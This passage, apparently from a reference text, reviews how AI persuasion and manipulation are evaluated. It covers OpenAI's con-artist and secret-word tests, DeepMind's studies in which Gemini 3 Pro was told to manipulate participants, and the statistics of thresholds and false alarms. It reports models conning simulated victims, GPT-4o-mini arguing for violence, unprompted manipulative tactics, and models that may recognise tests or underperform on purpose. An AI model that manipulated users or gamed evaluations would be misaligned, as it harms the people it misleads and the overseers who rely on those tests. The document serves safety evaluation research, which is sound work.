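The 95th percentile is a lower bar than it sounds, because a model that reached it could still lose to one human reply in 20. Those replies might all come from a few excellent posters who beat it nearly every time. On the scale by Morris and colleagues, the 95th percentile is only "Expert". However, OpenAI picked human replies that were already persuasive, so its models faced stronger competition than the average poster.

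A more serious problem is that the evaluators weren't the people who held the opinions. They rated how persuasive a reply seemed, so a reply could score well without changing anyone's mind. A reply that impresses a bystander may still irritate the person it is meant for. The forum is also public, so the models may have trained on some of the same discussions.

### Simulated victims

Two of OpenAI's other tests involved no people. In one of them, MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays somebody who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. GPT-4o, as the victim, paid the release version of o1 in 27% of 1,000 conversations, but gave away only 4% of the money overall, or about $15 each time it paid. A version of o1 without the safety measures received money less often (24%) but took slightly more of it overall (5%), so which version looks more manipulative depends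 on the measure.

In MakeMeSay, the model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word, such as "crate", without GPT-4o working out what the word is. OpenAI reported that o1 did about 20% better than GPT-4o in the same role.

Simulated victims cost little to use, and testers can use them for topics that would be unethical to try on people. Tests with them can show which tactics a model uses and whether a new model does better than the last one against the same victim, but not how many people would be fooled. GPT-4o, which plays the victim, has no financial pressures and no memory of being swindled, so it could be easier or harder to fool than a person. A model might also succeed by exploiting quirks of GPT-4o that people don't share.

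Using simulated people can even change how the model doing the persuading behaves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It used them in 30.3% of its replies to real people and 64.5% of those to simulated people. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, which the researchers could make more aggressive when no real person would read the replies.

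### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first rated their views from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition. A control group then read cards that argued mostly for one side.

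The other participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model not to deceive anyone in one version of the experiment, and to use manipulative tactics in the other. The table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
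|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For public policy, the manipulative model had an odds ratio of 2.1 compared with the cards:

$$\frac{0.49/0.51}{0.31/0.69} \approx 2.1$$

But the share of people who switched was about 1.6 times as high with the manipulative model (49% against 31%), not twice as high.

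The effects on behaviour were smaller. After the policy discussions, participants could give some of a £3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to a campaign group. About 15% donated after talking to the model and 12% after reading the cards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the investment task, 60% to 62% of those who had talked to the model risked some of an extra £1 on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards, a significant difference.

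More people also signed a petition for the model's side (about 39% or 40%, compared with 34%). However, the researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion, so part of the increase may just reflect that more people ended up on the model's side and could sign its petition.

The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements so that nobody could be harmed. This was the right decision, but it means the studies can't show what the model could do when the stakes are high. Results from one country also may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

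Google DeepMind used the same approach to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro was safe to release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain, in which the model was more effective than the cards on most measures but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level for manipulation and not near the "alert threshold", a lower level meant to give early warning. The report's section on manipulation doesn't give that threshold as a number, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was.

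In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described the critical level for manipulation as exploratory, but version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes one.

### Ability and inclination

How often a model tries to manipulate people may not show how well it can do so. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only a goal, but the two sets of instructions led to significantly different effects on participants in only three of 12 comparisons. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro used more of these tactics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no evidence that it was more effective.

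Some of the tactics may backfire. Participants changed their views less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting persuasion.

Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people. But measuring that effect doesn't show whether a model will try to manipulate people unasked, or refuse when asked. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) test models' willingness to persuade. They ask a model to persuade a simulated user of 600 claims, from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and a second model judges whether each reply attempts to persuade. In one conversation, GPT-4o-mini argued for hitting random pedestrians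 with a wrench, saying it could be a "wake-up call".

An argument that hardly anyone finds convincing can still win people over if it reaches enough of them. Kowal and colleagues point out that an argument that fails with one person may work on another, and that models can repeat it at little cost. If it worked on one listener in 10,000, a million conversations would persuade 100 people.

Their test uses direct instructions, so it can't show whether a model would secretly manipulate people for a goal of its own. To find out, testers would need to give the model an ordinary task in which manipulation would be useful and see whether it manipulates anyone.

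### A ladder of evidence

The ladder below ranks criteria from weaker to stronger evidence of danger. The criteria appear separately in the experiments and danger levels described so far. Their arrangement is this reference's own, and no developer has adopted it.

| Evidence | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Beating experts in one conversation | AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did | Speech, and experts such as salespeople |
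| Lasting change | 1.9 of 12.9 points remained after five to ten months | The effect of repeated conversations |
| Costly action | People gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to AI than to a canvasser | Gifts of people's own money |
| Action against a person's own interests | Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, and lost a reward | Serious losses |
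| Success with people who are warned or resist | Quiz takers who had caught Claude out still followed it 60.5% of the time | People with a strong reason to resist |
| Success outside paid studies | Individual cases, such as users who became deluded | A comparison with a control group |
| Success at scale | No clear evidence | A measured effect on a whole population |

The evidence is strong for the first row and weaker further down. For example, the evidence that a model can get people to act against their own interests is weak. Quiz takers lost money by following Claude, but they thought they were choosing the right answer. Getting someone to make a mistake about a fact is much easier than getting them to do something they know will hurt them.

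A model could also be dangerous without meeting every criterion. For example, its influence on a person doesn't have to last if it leads them to do something hard to undo, such as voting, making a bank transfer or revealing a password.

Testers could safely measure how well people resist a model's persuasion. They could give each participant £20 and a code word, and explain that a model will try to get the word and that anyone who reveals it loses the money. If none of 300 participants held out, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar people would. That would be much better evidence than a high percentile on ChangeMyView that a model had reached OpenAI's old critical level, which required it to sway "almost anyone". If half held out, the model would be far from that level. Some people might give up £20 out of boredom or curiosity, so testers would also need a control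 group facing a human persuader.

Evidence from outside paid studies is harder to get ethically. Kowal and colleagues mention an undisclosed persuasion study on ChangeMyView that raised severe ethical concerns. A charity could run a more acceptable experiment by randomly assigning its donors to a chatbot or a canvasser, telling them which it is, and comparing donations a year later. This would test whether a chatbot can persuade people to act at a cost to themselves, whether the effect lasts, and whether it works on people who know they are talking to an AI.

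### Reach, effect and decay

How far a campaign shifts the average voter depends on its reach and its effect, but also on how much of the effect has faded by polling day. Suppose a share $r$ of voters each have one conversation with a chatbot, which moves them by an average of $E$ points. If the effect halves every $h$ months, the average voter's opinion $t$ months later has moved by

$$\Delta = r\,E\,2^{-t/h}$$

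The table is based on the initial effect of 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and on the assumption that it halves every three months, which fits their follow-up survey. The last column is based instead on an assumed quick drop to the 1.9 points that remained. The values for reach are also assumptions.

| Share of voters reached | Conversation the day before the vote | Three months before, steady fading | Three months before, quick fading |
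|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.95 |

Elite debaters had an effect of 8.3 points. If they could talk to 10% of voters the day before a vote, they would move the average voter by 0.83 points, compared with 1.3 for AI. But there aren't enough elite debaters to talk to that many people, so AI's main contribution would be to make such a campaign possible.

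These figures are probably too high for a real campaign, where voters may respond less than paid participants do and the other side would also try to persuade them. They also describe opinions on single policies, which may have little effect on how people vote.

Nor is a shift in average agreement the same as the share of people converted. In each of these invented cases, the average of 100 voters rises by 10 points on a scale where 50 is neutral:

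| What happens | Average shift | Voters who change sides |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves from 20 to 30 | 10 points | 0 |
| Everyone moves from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 100 |
| Ten people move from 0 to 100 and the rest stay put | 10 points | 10 |

An average effect of 12.9 points doesn't mean that 12.9% of people changed their minds. To count conversions, researchers need each person's position before and after the conversation, and a control group. In the public policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, 49% of opponents switched sides after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 31% of those who read the cards, a difference of about 18 conversions per 100 opponents.

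Even that may overstate the net gain, because someone who moved only from 49 to 51 counts as a conversion. People who left the model's side also aren't subtracted, since the published counts group them with supporters whose views didn't become much stronger.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Testing many things at once can make a harmless model look dangerous. If a study has 12 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46% ($1-0.95^{12}$). Akbulut and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons.

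Automatic judges also make mistakes. In the Google DeepMind studies, a language model decided which replies were manipulative. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Experts agreed more with the model than with ordinary raters, but agreement was low in both cases.

Errors like these matter more after release, when manipulative replies may be rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is manipulative, and a judge catches 94% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 51 replies in every 1,000, and only about one of them will be manipulative. An investigator would need other evidence, such as many accounts pushing the same message, before concluding that someone was running a campaign.

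Missed dangers are more worrying because the harm may be permanent. A model's safety training can hide its ability. The release version of o1 refused to write political messages for one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, so OpenAI could compare only the version without safety measures. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training also made Gemini 3 Pro less engaging on health. A government that stole a model could remove this training and then train the model specifically to persuade, so a test meant to rule out danger should do both.

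Small studies can miss gradual improvement. If about 200 people per model start out opposed, and about half of them switch sides, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points between two models. If each new model persuades five percentage points more of these people than the last, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will usually find no significant difference, even though the total gain after three new models is 15 points. Comparing every model with the same old one would make the total gain easier to detect.

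A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of Google's reports on its newest model, says the model is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses such awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Manipulation tests need the same check, because a model that recognises an experiment could argue more honestly or less effectively than it would elsewhere.

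Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. If extra safeguards cost $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, they are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above $C/L$. For a loss 100 times as large as the cost, that is 1%. A developer therefore shouldn't need proof of danger before adding safeguards. Google DeepMind partly accepts this. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it adds safeguards as if the model had.

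### Signs that could appear before the harm

One early sign is manipulation that nobody asked for. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro only to help simulated people reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind's 2025 report found that Gemini 3 Pro did this more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate is low, and there is no evidence that the tactics made the model more effective, but a continued rise would be a reason to investigate before a model did any damage.

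Another sign would be that people trust a model more as they keep talking to it. An experiment with weekly conversations could detect this on harmless subjects, such as which charity deserves a small donation. Claude's advantage over people shrank during the quiz. If a newer model's advantage grew from week to week instead, the effect of a single conversation would understate the danger.

Testers could also track whether more people give up the £20 in the code-word experiment, and whether changes in opinion start to predict changes in behaviour, which they didn't in the petition and donation experiments. Either change would be more alarming than a few extra points on an opinion scale.

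Some of these tests take months, and a developer may want to release a new model before they finish. The developer could run the long tests on a model already in use, then give both models the same short tests. If the new model did much better on the short tests, the developer would have a reason to limit its release until they had repeated the long tests on it.
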